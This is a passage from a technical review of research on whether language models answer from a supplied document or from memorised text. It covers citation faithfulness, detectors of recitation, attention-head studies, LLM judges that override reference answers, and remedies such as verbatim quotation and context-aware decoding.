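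Molfetta and colleagues call this sycophancy and conclude that larger models are more prone to it. It is a serious failure for someone who needs to know the actual law, but many of the same answers would be correct in a grounded task. Llama's higher score with the altered acts doesn't necessarily mean it was more sceptical. It also did worst with the real acts, so it may have read both versions less well.

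Models with stronger memory were not reliably harder to mislead. On medical exam questions, Gemini's accuracy fell from 86.9% without any text to 18.8% with a misleading one, while GPT-OSS 120B's fell from 84.1% to 54.8%.

A model with search tools can look up the original instead of choosing between a doubtful text and its memory. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted errors into excerpts from real American legal briefs. With access to a legal database, GPT-5 caught 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented rulings. But its overall scores imply that only about 40% of its warnings were right.

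### Court rulings with invented citations

American judges often cite an earlier case with a short note of its holding, or what the court decided. In CaseHOLD, a benchmark of 5,314 questions, a model must choose which of five such notes was removed from a passage. A model trained on court opinions might have memorised the missing words or learned to associate them with the name of the case.

*Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (Arvin, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o was reading legal passages or reciting what it knew about them. GPT-4o mini replaced the case names and citations with invented ones and left the legal reasoning unchanged. The median passage needed 91 single-character edits, about a tenth of its text. With the altered passages, GPT-4o's macro F1, an accuracy measure averaged over the five answer positions, fell from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same.

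This is evidence against recitation on this task, at least recitation that depends on the name of a case. About 640 answers (12%) changed, far more than the small drop in the score would require, so many of the changes must have cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. That looks more like ordinary sensitivity to wording than the loss of memorised answers.

Arvin acknowledges that the test isn't conclusive. The rest of the passage and all five options kept their original wording, and a model can recognise a text without its names.

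### When memory interfered

Memory caused the most trouble when the input did not contain the answer. The Chinese cases came without statutes, so the models had to recall the law from memory and usually used the current version. The questions about research ideas concerned the literature at a past date, and the models could not easily exclude what they had learned about later work. By contrast, the tests on EU acts and American rulings included a passage from which the models could work out an answer, and they mostly used it.

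Models don't always follow a passage they are given, as the altered puzzles showed. Solving those puzzles took a method as well as a fact, and the familiar method came with the old answer. In the EU questions, the altered acts pointed to one of the listed options, which probably made the acts easier to follow.

The studies also differ in their models, subjects and scoring, so this explanation remains tentative. The test could be repeated on the same cases with both versions of the relevant Chinese statutes, and their dates, supplied to the model. That would show how much of the problem comes from the missing text. None of the studies tested a model on a long, famous statute with one amended deadline, where nearly all the text would match what the model remembers.

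In another experiment, Akarajaradwong and colleagues let models search Thai law for themselves and switched the collection from the current text to the text in force at the time of each case. The switch recovered some of the lost points, but only for the models that searched.

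## Tracing a single answer to the text or to memory

The tests in the earlier sections measure how often a model recites across many questions. Someone with a single answer about a contract needs to know whether that answer came from the supplied text or from the model's memory. Many systems already seem to show this. A search program retrieves several passages, and the model ends each sentence of its answer with the number of a passage, which readers naturally take to be the source of the sentence.

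### Three questions about a citation

A citation raises three separate questions:

1. Does the passage support the claim?
2. Did the passage cause the model to make the claim?
3. Could the model have made the claim without the passage?

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the passage supports the statement. It is faithful if it is correct and the passage also causally influenced the statement. If the model answers from memory and then finds a passage that seems to fit, they call the citation post-rationalised.

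In their example, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin. One document states this, and another only praises Berlin's night-life. If the model read the answer in the first document and cites it, the citation is correct and faithful. If it remembered the answer and then found the first document, the citation is correct but post-rationalised. The user sees the same output in both cases, and the citation would look wrong only if it pointed to the night-life document.

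A closed-book test answers the third question, but a "yes" doesn't settle the second. When the text and the model's memory agree, either might have been enough to produce the answer, so the answer may not have a single cause.

Wallat and colleagues give two conditions that a faithful citation should meet, rather than one decisive test of faithfulness. If the relevant information in the cited document changes, the model should change its statement or get it from somewhere else. Adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation as long as the answer stays the same. Researchers have run experiments on both conditions.

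Asking the model where it got an answer is unreliable. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) points out that a model might judge whether the answer fits what it knows, without using any record of how it produced the answer.

### Planting an answer's words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested the second condition on Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to give cited answers. The model answered general-knowledge questions from five retrieved passages. The researchers then took a short phrase for which the model had cited a passage, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another passage that the model had not cited for it. They asked the question again with the altered passage in the input.

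A bare phrase added to the end of an unrelated passage supports nothing, so a model that cites it is probably just matching words. Among answers that used the phrase again, Command R+ cited the altered passage 12% of the time when it was a random document, 57% when it was a relevant passage the model had previously left uncited, and 55% when it was one the model had cited for something else.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

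They also added a control that the first experiment lacked, and calculated

effect of planting = share citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them

For a passage that the answer had not cited, the second share is almost always zero, because removing the planted words restores the original input and the researchers had set the model to give the same output for the same input. The control matters more for a passage that the answer already cites in another sentence. If the researchers had counted whether the new answer cited such a passage anywhere, planting would have appeared to succeed in 79% to 90% of cases, even though the answer cited the passage in 100% of cases without planting.

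When the words were planted in previously uncited passages, the citation moved for 145 of 1,123 claims (13%) on three sets of Wikipedia questions. On a fourth set, based on other web text, it moved for only 2.9%. These rates are well below the 57% for Command R+, but the two studies used different models, planted phrases and counting methods, so the gap doesn't show that Qwen cites more faithfully.

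Neither experiment shows that the answers came from memory. Qwen may have read Ledger's name in the article and then cited the wrong passage. The experiments show that a citation can depend on where the answer's words appear, whatever produced the answer. But Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may have been following the prompt, which told it to answer from the passages and cite exactly one per sentence. After the edit, the episode summary did contain the words "Heath Ledger plays the". Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how many of the citations this might explain.

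### Training models to give correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan mainly wanted to know whether reinforcement learning on verifiable answers makes citations more faithful. This training rewards a model each time a program finds that its final answer to a question matches a reference. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other teams had trained from it. The table gives the percentage of claims for which each model's citation moved to the planted words.

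| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents was reliably better than the original model. The only difference too large to be explained by chance was on RAGTruth, where R-Search was 3 points worse. The study would probably have detected a change of about 7 points but could have missed a smaller one.

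The reward explains this fairly well, because it depends mainly on the final answer and there is no penalty for citing the wrong passage. R-Search also gives some credit for steps in the search. Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalizing citations that follow planted words, but haven't tried it.

The researchers also gave every model the same five passages and didn't let the agents search, although their developers had trained them to. Agents that chose their own passages might cite them differently. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, so the two models' rates come from different selections of questions.

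### Changing a value and asking again

For the first condition, *Cited but Unused* (November 2026) tests what happens when the cited information changes. The researchers gave models questions, each with five Wikipedia passages, and looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked again. Longpre and colleagues used the same swap in 2021, but *Cited but Unused* applies it to answers with citations.

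For instance, when the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967, a text answer. When the passages about *Smokey and the Bandit* contained 1952, the same model answered 1977, a memory answer, and cited three of those passages. The researchers left out cases where the question contained the number.

The table covers the claims that could be traced to either the text or memory. The last two columns show how often those claims had a citation, excluding answers that mentioned the conflict.

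| Model | Claims from memory | Share from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Text claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

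The four models with more than 1.5 billion weights cited passages about as often for remembered claims as for other claims, so a citation didn't help distinguish the two. The citations on remembered claims were also wrong, because the researchers had removed the original number from every passage.

Larger Qwen models answered from memory more often. This may be because they knew more of the answers, since the rates include claims that a model could not have recited. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number for 220 claims, and it gave a memory answer for 29 of these, or 13.2%.

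The rates also depended on how far the researchers moved a date:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | Qwen2.5-14B, from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Since models may sensibly reject an implausible date, the smallest changes probably give the best estimate of how often a model ignores a believable text.

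Qwen2.5-14B flagged the conflict in 25.7% of all records. For example, when the edited passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, it gave that year and added that the dates seemed unusually high. The researchers counted these answers as coming from the text. Leaving them out would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

An early version of the experiment produced higher rates because the researchers had changed the passages but not their titles. A model could still read 2016 in the title "2016 Summer Olympics" when the text below it said 2029. Correcting this lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama.

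Three people then judged 120 answers from Qwen2.5-14B without seeing the automatic labels. Their majority verdict matched the label 82.8% of the time. Most disagreements were over answers that followed the passage but objected to it. The judges tended to attribute these answers to memory.

The method needs a number to change, and the longer explanations and lists in two other question sets rarely had one. Between 19% and 24% of records contained neither the original number nor the false one. Even when a model answers from memory after the passage is edited, that doesn't prove its first answer came from memory. The model may have read the original passage, which agreed with what it knew, and fallen back on memory only when the edit created a conflict.

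### Checking whether the passage supports the claim

Changing the text and asking again requires generating a second answer. *Cited but Unused* therefore compared ten less compute-intensive ways of predicting which claims came from memory, using the labels from the edits as the correct answers.

The comparison of detectors used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen memory claim a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen text claim, with a tie counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

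The standard way to check a citation is with an entailment model, a smaller language model that judges whether one text implies another. The researchers gave each claim the score of its best passage:

support = the highest value of P(passage implies claim) among the retrieved passages

Low support was treated as a sign of memory. AUROC averaged 0.51 across the six models, no better than chance. Three other entailment models did little better.

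One would expect this when the document is unaltered, because a passage that gives the right year supports the claim whether the model read the year or recalled it.

One of the tests also revealed a weakness in the entailment model. The researchers applied it to the edited passages that Qwen2.5-7B had cited. None of the 35 passages cited for memory claims contained the number in the claim, compared with 96.5% of those cited for text claims. Searching each passage for the number would have separated the two groups almost completely, but the entailment model scored 0.53 and on average gave the memory claims more support. The passages cited for memory claims contradicted the answers, so this result can't be due to models choosing passages that agree with their answers, which is how the researchers explain the failure of support checks.

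### Removing passages

Another approach is to take a passage away and see whether the model becomes less likely to give the same answer:

effect of passage i = log p(answer | question, all passages) − log p(answer | question, all passages except i)

A large positive value means that the answer depended on that passage, so a claim made from memory should have low values for all passages. The method worked poorly. When each claim was scored by the largest effect among the passages, the AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model. ContextCite, a more elaborate method that removes many random combinations of passages, scored 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B.

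Removing one passage at a time can make every passage seem unimportant when the text repeats a fact. If three passages give the same year, the model can still read it in the other two. Removing every passage that states the fact avoids this problem and raised the AUROC to between 0.62 and 0.75.

Memory causes a similar problem, as Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) explain in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. In their example, a passage of documentation for pandas, a Python data library, correctly states that `df.append()` works in version 1. A model that has memorized this will give the same answer without the passage, so a removal test will score the passage as irrelevant. A system that discards low-scoring passages could then throw away the evidence a programmer needs to check the answer.

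To control what the models knew, the researchers trained three open models further on a collection of cybersecurity documents. They compared how four attribution methods ranked the same passages before and after this training. If a passage supports an answer, its ranking shouldn't change because the model has learned the same information. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical.

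Trinh and colleagues also built inputs that mixed passages from the training documents with passages from documents the models had not been trained on. None of the four methods could reliably tell the two kinds apart. The correct labels depended on which documents were in the training data, but a model may still have used a familiar passage from its input. Even a perfect score would therefore have shown what the model had been exposed to, not whether it used the input or its memory.

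### Comparing the probabilities with and without the text

The most successful methods in *Cited but Unused* also removed all the passages, but they looked only at the disputed word, such as the year in a sentence about a film. If v is that word,

contrast = log p(v | question, text) − log p(v | question)

Both probabilities are also conditioned on the part of the answer before v. The contrast is large when the text made the word much more likely, and small when the model would have been nearly as likely to write it without the text. The researchers treated a small contrast as a sign of memory.

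This contrast had an average AUROC of 0.77 over the six models. A close variant, which measures how much the text changes the model's uncertainty about the next word, averaged 0.79. Comparing whole sentences gave only 0.67 to 0.70, probably because most words in a sentence have little to do with the disputed fact. (Some methods use the same contrast while a model is writing, to push its answers towards the text.)

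An invented example shows why even the best of these scores has a basic limitation:

| What happened | Probability of the year with the text | Probability without it | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model didn't know the year and read it | 0.95 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| The model knew the year and recited it | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| The model knew the year but read it anyway | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The score distinguishes a model that already knew the answer from one that didn't, but it can't distinguish the last two rows. When the model already knows the answer, reading it from the text and reciting it from memory give the same pair of probabilities.

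The results for the separate parts of the formula support this. The probability without the text had an average AUROC of 0.74 by itself, nearly as good as the full contrast. The probability with the text averaged 0.45, no better than chance. Once the right year is in the input, the model is about equally sure of it whether or not it already knew the year.

The same limitation appears in the 220 claims for which Qwen2.5-7B could produce the number without passages. The model followed the edited text for 191 of them, so knowing an answer made recitation more likely but still fairly uncommon. The AUROC fell to 0.65 among these claims. It was 0.81 among the 205 claims for which the model couldn't produce the number, but only six of those were memory claims.

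In those six cases, the model gave the original number even though the passages no longer contained it and the model had failed to produce it without them. The surrounding text may have helped it remember, as the NoCha team suggested could happen with novels, but six cases are too few to establish that.

The method also requires the user to specify which word is in dispute. A user with an ordinary answer doesn't know this, so the researchers tried scoring every number in each answer and using the most suspicious one. On Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.67. The disputed number was the most suspicious in 51% of answers, compared with 26% for a random pick.

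### How many warnings would be right

Even a fairly good detector, with an AUROC of 0.79, will produce many false alarms because most claims come from the text. Suppose a system makes 1,000 claims and 8% of them come from memory. Suppose also that a detector catches 70% of the memory claims and wrongly flags 25% of the rest, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.8 allows.

| | From memory | From the text | Total |
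|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 56 | 230 | 286 |
| **Not flagged** | 24 | 690 | 714 |
| **Total** | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Only 56 of the 286 warnings, or about 20%, are right. The detector also misses 24 memory claims.

Whether such warnings are worthwhile depends on the cost of each mistake. If missing a memory claim is c times as bad as a false alarm, *Cited but Unused* shows that flagging helps only when

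share of warnings that are right > 1 ÷ (1 + c)

In this example, c would have to be more than about 4.1. That could be realistic for a legal filing, where a false alarm wastes a few minutes of someone's time and a missed error might decide a case.

If a missed memory claim is as bad as a false alarm, at least half the warnings would have to be right to justify flagging. None of the six models reached that share, however few claims the researchers flagged. The best result was 45%, for Qwen2.5-14B. When the researchers treated a missed memory claim as five times as bad as a false alarm, flagging 35% of that model's claims reduced the weighted total of errors by 46%.

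### Evidence from inside the model

All these methods use the model's output or the probabilities behind it. With an open model, researchers can also look at the calculations that produce them. Much of this work concerns attention heads, the parts of a model that pick out information from earlier in the input and pass it on. A model has hundreds or more of them, arranged in layers.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, introduced the test using false statements about capital cities, which Fouilhé and colleagues later repeated on more models. They calculated how much each of the 384 heads in a small Pythia model raised the score of the false capital, such as London for Poland, compared with the real one. Some heads consistently favoured the remembered city and others the one in the text. Reversing and weakening the output of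 a single head that favoured the remembered city made the model give the city in the text 88% of the time and the remembered city only 4%. Pushing the model towards the remembered city was harder, and the effect didn't always carry over to other kinds of question.

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) similarly divided the most influential heads into "memory heads" and "context heads" and located the conflict at the point where the model combines their outputs. If heads had such fixed roles, researchers might be able to trace an answer fairly easily by checking which kind of head contributed more.

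Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the roles are not fixed. They switched off individual heads in Gemma-2b, a small model from Google, and measured how the probability of the text answer changed. They did this with a single false sentence and again with a coherent paragraph in support of the same falsehood. These are the four heads with the largest effects in the first test:

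| Layer and head | Change with one false sentence | Change with a coherent paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

With the single sentence, switching off any of the four heads made the text answer more likely, so all four had been lowering its probability. With the paragraph, switching off either of the last two made the text answer less likely, so those two had been raising it. A head's label from one experiment is therefore poor evidence of where the answer to a different input came from.

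The heads also interact. Li and colleagues tried to restore the memory answer in the paragraph test by switching off heads that had each helped when switched off alone. Switching off the best three raised the answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.24, but switching off the best ten raised it only to 0.14.

*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a more optimistic account of using heads to trace answers. It separates heads that process the instructions from those that retrieve information from the text. According to a presentation of the *Atlas*, the retrieval heads reliably show whether an answer came from the text or from memory, and can also be used to locate the words it came from. The paper itself calls its work on tracing sources preliminary.

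In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what leads a model to add a citation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it had used it. The researchers then copied pieces of the model's internal activity from one run into the other to see which pieces made it start or stop citing.

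The model's decision to cite the document depended heavily on whether the subject of the question also appeared there. Copying the activity at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to switch the citation on or off, although the question was the same in both runs. The activity at the answer was not among the strongest influences. The model may therefore cite a document because the document mentions Uganda, even if the model remembered that the capital is Kampala.

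This fits the planting experiments, in which a few matching words moved a citation. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model produces the citation in parallel with the answer, but they didn't trace how it produced the answer, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. They also studied only one fairly small model.

A different approach is to train a classifier, or probe, to recognise the source of an answer from the model's overall internal activity. Bae and colleagues had limited success with this on code. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, got much better results with Wikipedia passages by making only one source available for each answer. They first tested whether a model could recall a name without the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so the model had to remember it. If it couldn't, they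 left the name in, so the model had to read it.

They did this for three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The best probes scored 0.95 to 0.96 on macro-F1, here an accuracy measure averaged over the two sources. Classifiers that saw only the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording gave some clue to the source, but not nearly enough to explain the probes' scores. Without further training, the probes were also 92% to 99% accurate on two other sets of questions.

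These results suggest that a model's internal activity contains more information than its output probabilities about whether an answer came from the text or from memory. *Cited but Unused* found almost nothing useful in the probabilities while the text was in the input, but it didn't test internal activity.

The probes still haven't been shown to work on names that are both known to the model and present in the passage, such as Nick Carraway in an unaltered copy of *The Great Gatsby*. This is the case that matters most for famous texts. Brink and colleagues trained the probes on names that were either known to the model and missing from the passage, or unknown and present. A probe could therefore do well by detecting only whether the model knew the name, or only whether the name was in the passage.

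## Supervising work that must rest on a document

Most people who rely on a model's answer can't inspect its internal activity, and they can learn little from a citation about where the answer came from. But they can set up the task to make recitation less likely, and test how much remains.

### Who is exposed

People who work with variants of well-known documents are most at risk. Examples include a lawyer checking a contract adapted from an industry standard form, a programmer reviewing a company's modified copy of a popular library, and a journalist summarising the revised version of a widely discussed paper. These readers often care most about what differs from the familiar version, and a model that recites the familiar version gets those differences wrong.

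An accuracy score can hide this problem. Suppose 196 of a contract's 200 terms match the standard form. A model that ignored the contract and recited the form would get 98% of the terms right but miss all four changes.

Tests on famous documents can also mislead, because the model may answer from memory. GPT-4 answered 61% of NovelQA's multiple-choice questions without the novels, but it would have no such memory of a company's internal report. An adapted standard form is riskier than either, because the model remembers the standard wording, which is wrong wherever the form was changed.

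### Judges that override the reference answer

A company that produces thousands of answers can't have a person compare each one with its document, so it may use a second model as a judge. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of this. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate is correct according to the reference.

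One question is who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup. The original reference answer is Gianluigi Buffon. The researchers made a plausible swap to Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, and a random swap to Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. They had GPT-4o write a candidate answer to match each reference. The judge should accept a candidate answer that matches the reference it is given and reject one that doesn't.

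They tested 13 judges on four question sets, using swapped references that conflicted with what the judges had learned in training. The table shows some of the results for plausible swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions. Its last two columns cover only the swapped references.

| Judge | Accuracy, original references | Accuracy, swapped references | Matching answers rejected | Memory answers accepted |
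|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.4% | 98.1% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.2% | 95.7% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.7% | 82.3% | 23.8% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.0% | 78.8% | 5.9% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% | 6.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 84.7% | 69.1% | 2.7% | 59.2% |

The last column shows the more dangerous mistake for a grounded task, because a judge that accepts answers from memory fails to catch recitation. GPT-4o mostly made the opposite mistake and rejected answers that agreed with the reference, which would waste a reviewer's time. Qwen-2.5-72B is lenient in general. It accepted 31% of the wrong answers even with the original references, so the conflict explains only part of its 59%.

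Random swaps lowered accuracy more. GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what it would have scored by accepting everything. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, and by no more than 2.8 points on any of the four sets. Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness persists in stronger models, but their results suggest that GPT-5 has largely overcome it on this task. However, comparing one sentence with a short reference is much easier than checking a summary against a long contract.

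Other results also suggest that the judges relied on memory. Judges were about as accurate with a swapped reference as with the original when the swapped one matched what they already believed. Accuracy fell more when the swapped name was a celebrity's, and less when the question was about fast-changing facts.

The researchers then tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on SciQ when they swapped the references.

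| Prompt | Random swaps | Plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Instruction to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Majority vote over several reasoned answers | 65.4 | 11.8 |

None of these solved the problem, and when the swaps were random, reasoning made it worse. In one case, the reference and the candidate answer both named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o reasoned that the reference was wrong, that the answer should be Shere Khan, and that the candidate was therefore incorrect. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the model had overridden the reference in the same kind of way.

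Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. Qwen-3-30B scored 49.3% on the randomly swapped references, while the version trained to think before answering scored 85.2%.

### When the judge makes the same mistake

A judge model can also miss a recited answer because it misreads the document in the same way as the supervised model. If both learned a standard contract during training, the supervised model may give the usual notice period instead of the one in the document, and the judge may accept it.

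Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured shared mistakes directly. They had 15 open models judge the same claims, and calculated the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted:

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept the same false claim in 0.5% of cases. With a correlation of 0.3, both would accept it in about 2.5% of cases, five times as many.

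Pairing models from different families did little to reduce shared error. The researchers compared pairs using two kinds of probe that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind, the correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but shared error only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, shared error rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy also matters, so a less accurate judge from another company may be no improvement.

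*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may reflect mistakes in the answer key, which would count two correct models as sharing an error.

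Adding more judges has limited value for the same reason. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21 and provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula gives the same result:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Judges may also approve too many answers. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, had 11 models mark other models' answers without a reference. On average, each judge overstated the share of correct answers by 11 to 22 percentage points.

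None of these studies tested whether a judge catches an answer that another model recited instead of reading the document. The shared errors could be even more common in such cases, because a well-known standard term would suggest the same wrong answer to both models.

Asking the judge about two contradictory claims separately is a partial check. Suppose a standard lease gives 30 days' notice, but the lease in question gives 3. If the judge accepts both "the notice period is 3 days" and "the notice period is 30 days", it has made a mistake. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts, after a correction for their tendency to say yes. But a judge that relies on the standard lease would probably accept 30 days and reject 3, and the check would miss this error because the two answers are consistent.

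### Telling the model to use only the document

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt, such as "Answer only from the document below." Jeripity Venkata's models always followed a similar instruction when the document was a single sentence, but the models in *Task Matters* sometimes relied on memory when the passage was longer.

Forbidding outside knowledge could also discourage the model from warning about a likely mistake in the document, so the prompt should say whether warnings are welcome.

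Repeating the passage can strengthen its influence, but this has drawbacks. When Sun and colleagues asked models to report two conflicting answers, the remaining errors tended to favour the answer that appeared more often. Repeating a whole contract also roughly doubles the text the model has to process. Repeating only the relevant clause would add less text, but someone would have to find that clause first.

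### Requiring exact quotations

A stricter approach lets the system return only words copied from the document. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for questions about more than 100,000 research papers on language technology. The system retrieves passages, selects the relevant words and shows them to the user. The wording can't come from a model's memory, but the system can still select the wrong words.

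The researchers tested the selection step on 100 passages retrieved for 20 queries, and marked the relevant words in each passage themselves. They scored each system on precision, the share of its selected words that they had also marked, and recall, the share of their marked words that it found. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A small model that the researchers trained for the task had the highest F1 score, 53.6%, compared with 48.7% for the best general language model. Its precision was 65.4% and its recall was 45.4%, so it missed more than half of the relevant words. The test was small, and the researchers say that deciding which words are relevant was often subjective.

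One query was about how many training examples for hate speech detection remained after downsampling (discarding some of the data). One of the retrieved passages described a related dataset but didn't mention downsampling. Four of the systems quoted parts of that passage, including text about the dataset's size, and the quotations were accurate but didn't answer the question. In a contract, missing a passage could be just as harmful, since an accurate quotation of clause 5 is misleading if clause 19 overrides it.

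An ordinary chat model told to quote may also write the quotation from memory, so a program should search the supplied text for each quotation, word for word. If the model quotes "30 days' notice" from a lease that gives 3, the search will fail, revealing the mistake. The search takes very little computation, but it only checks the words inside the quotation marks. A model could quote an unchanged sentence correctly, then state the notice period from memory in its own words. Entailment models did no better than chance at detecting such remembered claims.

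### Renaming the document or comparing versions

Replacing familiar names in a document before giving it to the model may make the model less likely to recall the known version. This is easiest with code, although an agent may then need many more steps to navigate the codebase.

Replacing the names in other documents takes longer, and models may make more mistakes with the new names, as they did in *MemoReason*. In a contract, a program could quickly replace the parties' names with "Company A" and "Company B", but the model could still recognise a standard form by the wording of its clauses, and changing that wording could alter their legal meaning.

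If the user has a copy of the known version, it's usually better to compare the two with a file-comparison program, which can list every difference without relying on a model's memory. The model can then explain what each change means. This works particularly well for a modified library, whose original code is public. It works less well for a reorganised contract, because a clause that has only moved may appear as one deletion and one addition. The user also has to choose the right edition of the standard form.

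A user without a second copy can ask the model how the document differs from the version it memorized, as Anthropic's staff did with *The Great Gatsby*. If the model memorized the original only vaguely, it may miss real changes or report ones that aren't there, so the user should treat its list as places to check and not assume that the rest of the document matches the original.

### Context-aware decoding

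Another approach changes how the model chooses words. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which calculates the probability of each next word with and without the supplied text. It then favours words that the text made more likely:

new score = p(with text) × (p(with text) ÷ p(without text))^α

The method then rescales the scores to add up to 1. α sets the strength of the adjustment, and an α of 0 gives ordinary decoding. The researchers used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for texts that contradicted the model's memory.

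Take the altered *Gatsby* in which Nick Carraway sells pianos, and suppose that only two words are possible. With α = 1 and some invented probabilities, the calculation is:

| Word | Probability without the text | Probability with the text | Score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bonds | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 × (0.60 ÷ 0.90) = 0.40 | 0.20 |
| pianos | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 × (0.40 ÷ 0.10) = 1.60 | 0.80 |

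Ordinary decoding would output "bonds" because the model's memory still outweighs the text. Context-aware decoding outputs "pianos" because the text made that word four times as likely.

The method helped older models considerably. LLaMA-30B's accuracy on passages with swapped names rose from 9.6% to 37.7%, though it still failed most of them. On a test that asked models to finish a proverb with an unusual word, such as ending "Better late than" with "early", its accuracy rose from 25.8% to 50.6%.

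The adjustment can also make a correct answer wrong. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, asked a model who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and supplied a passage that named Michael Gambon. The model answered correctly both with and without the passage, but context-aware decoding changed its answer to Richard Harris, the first actor. To see how the formula can do this, suppose Gambon's probability falls from 0.90 without the text to 0.70 with it, while Harris's rises from 0.10 to 0.30. Gambon is still much more likely, but the adjustment gives Harris 62%.

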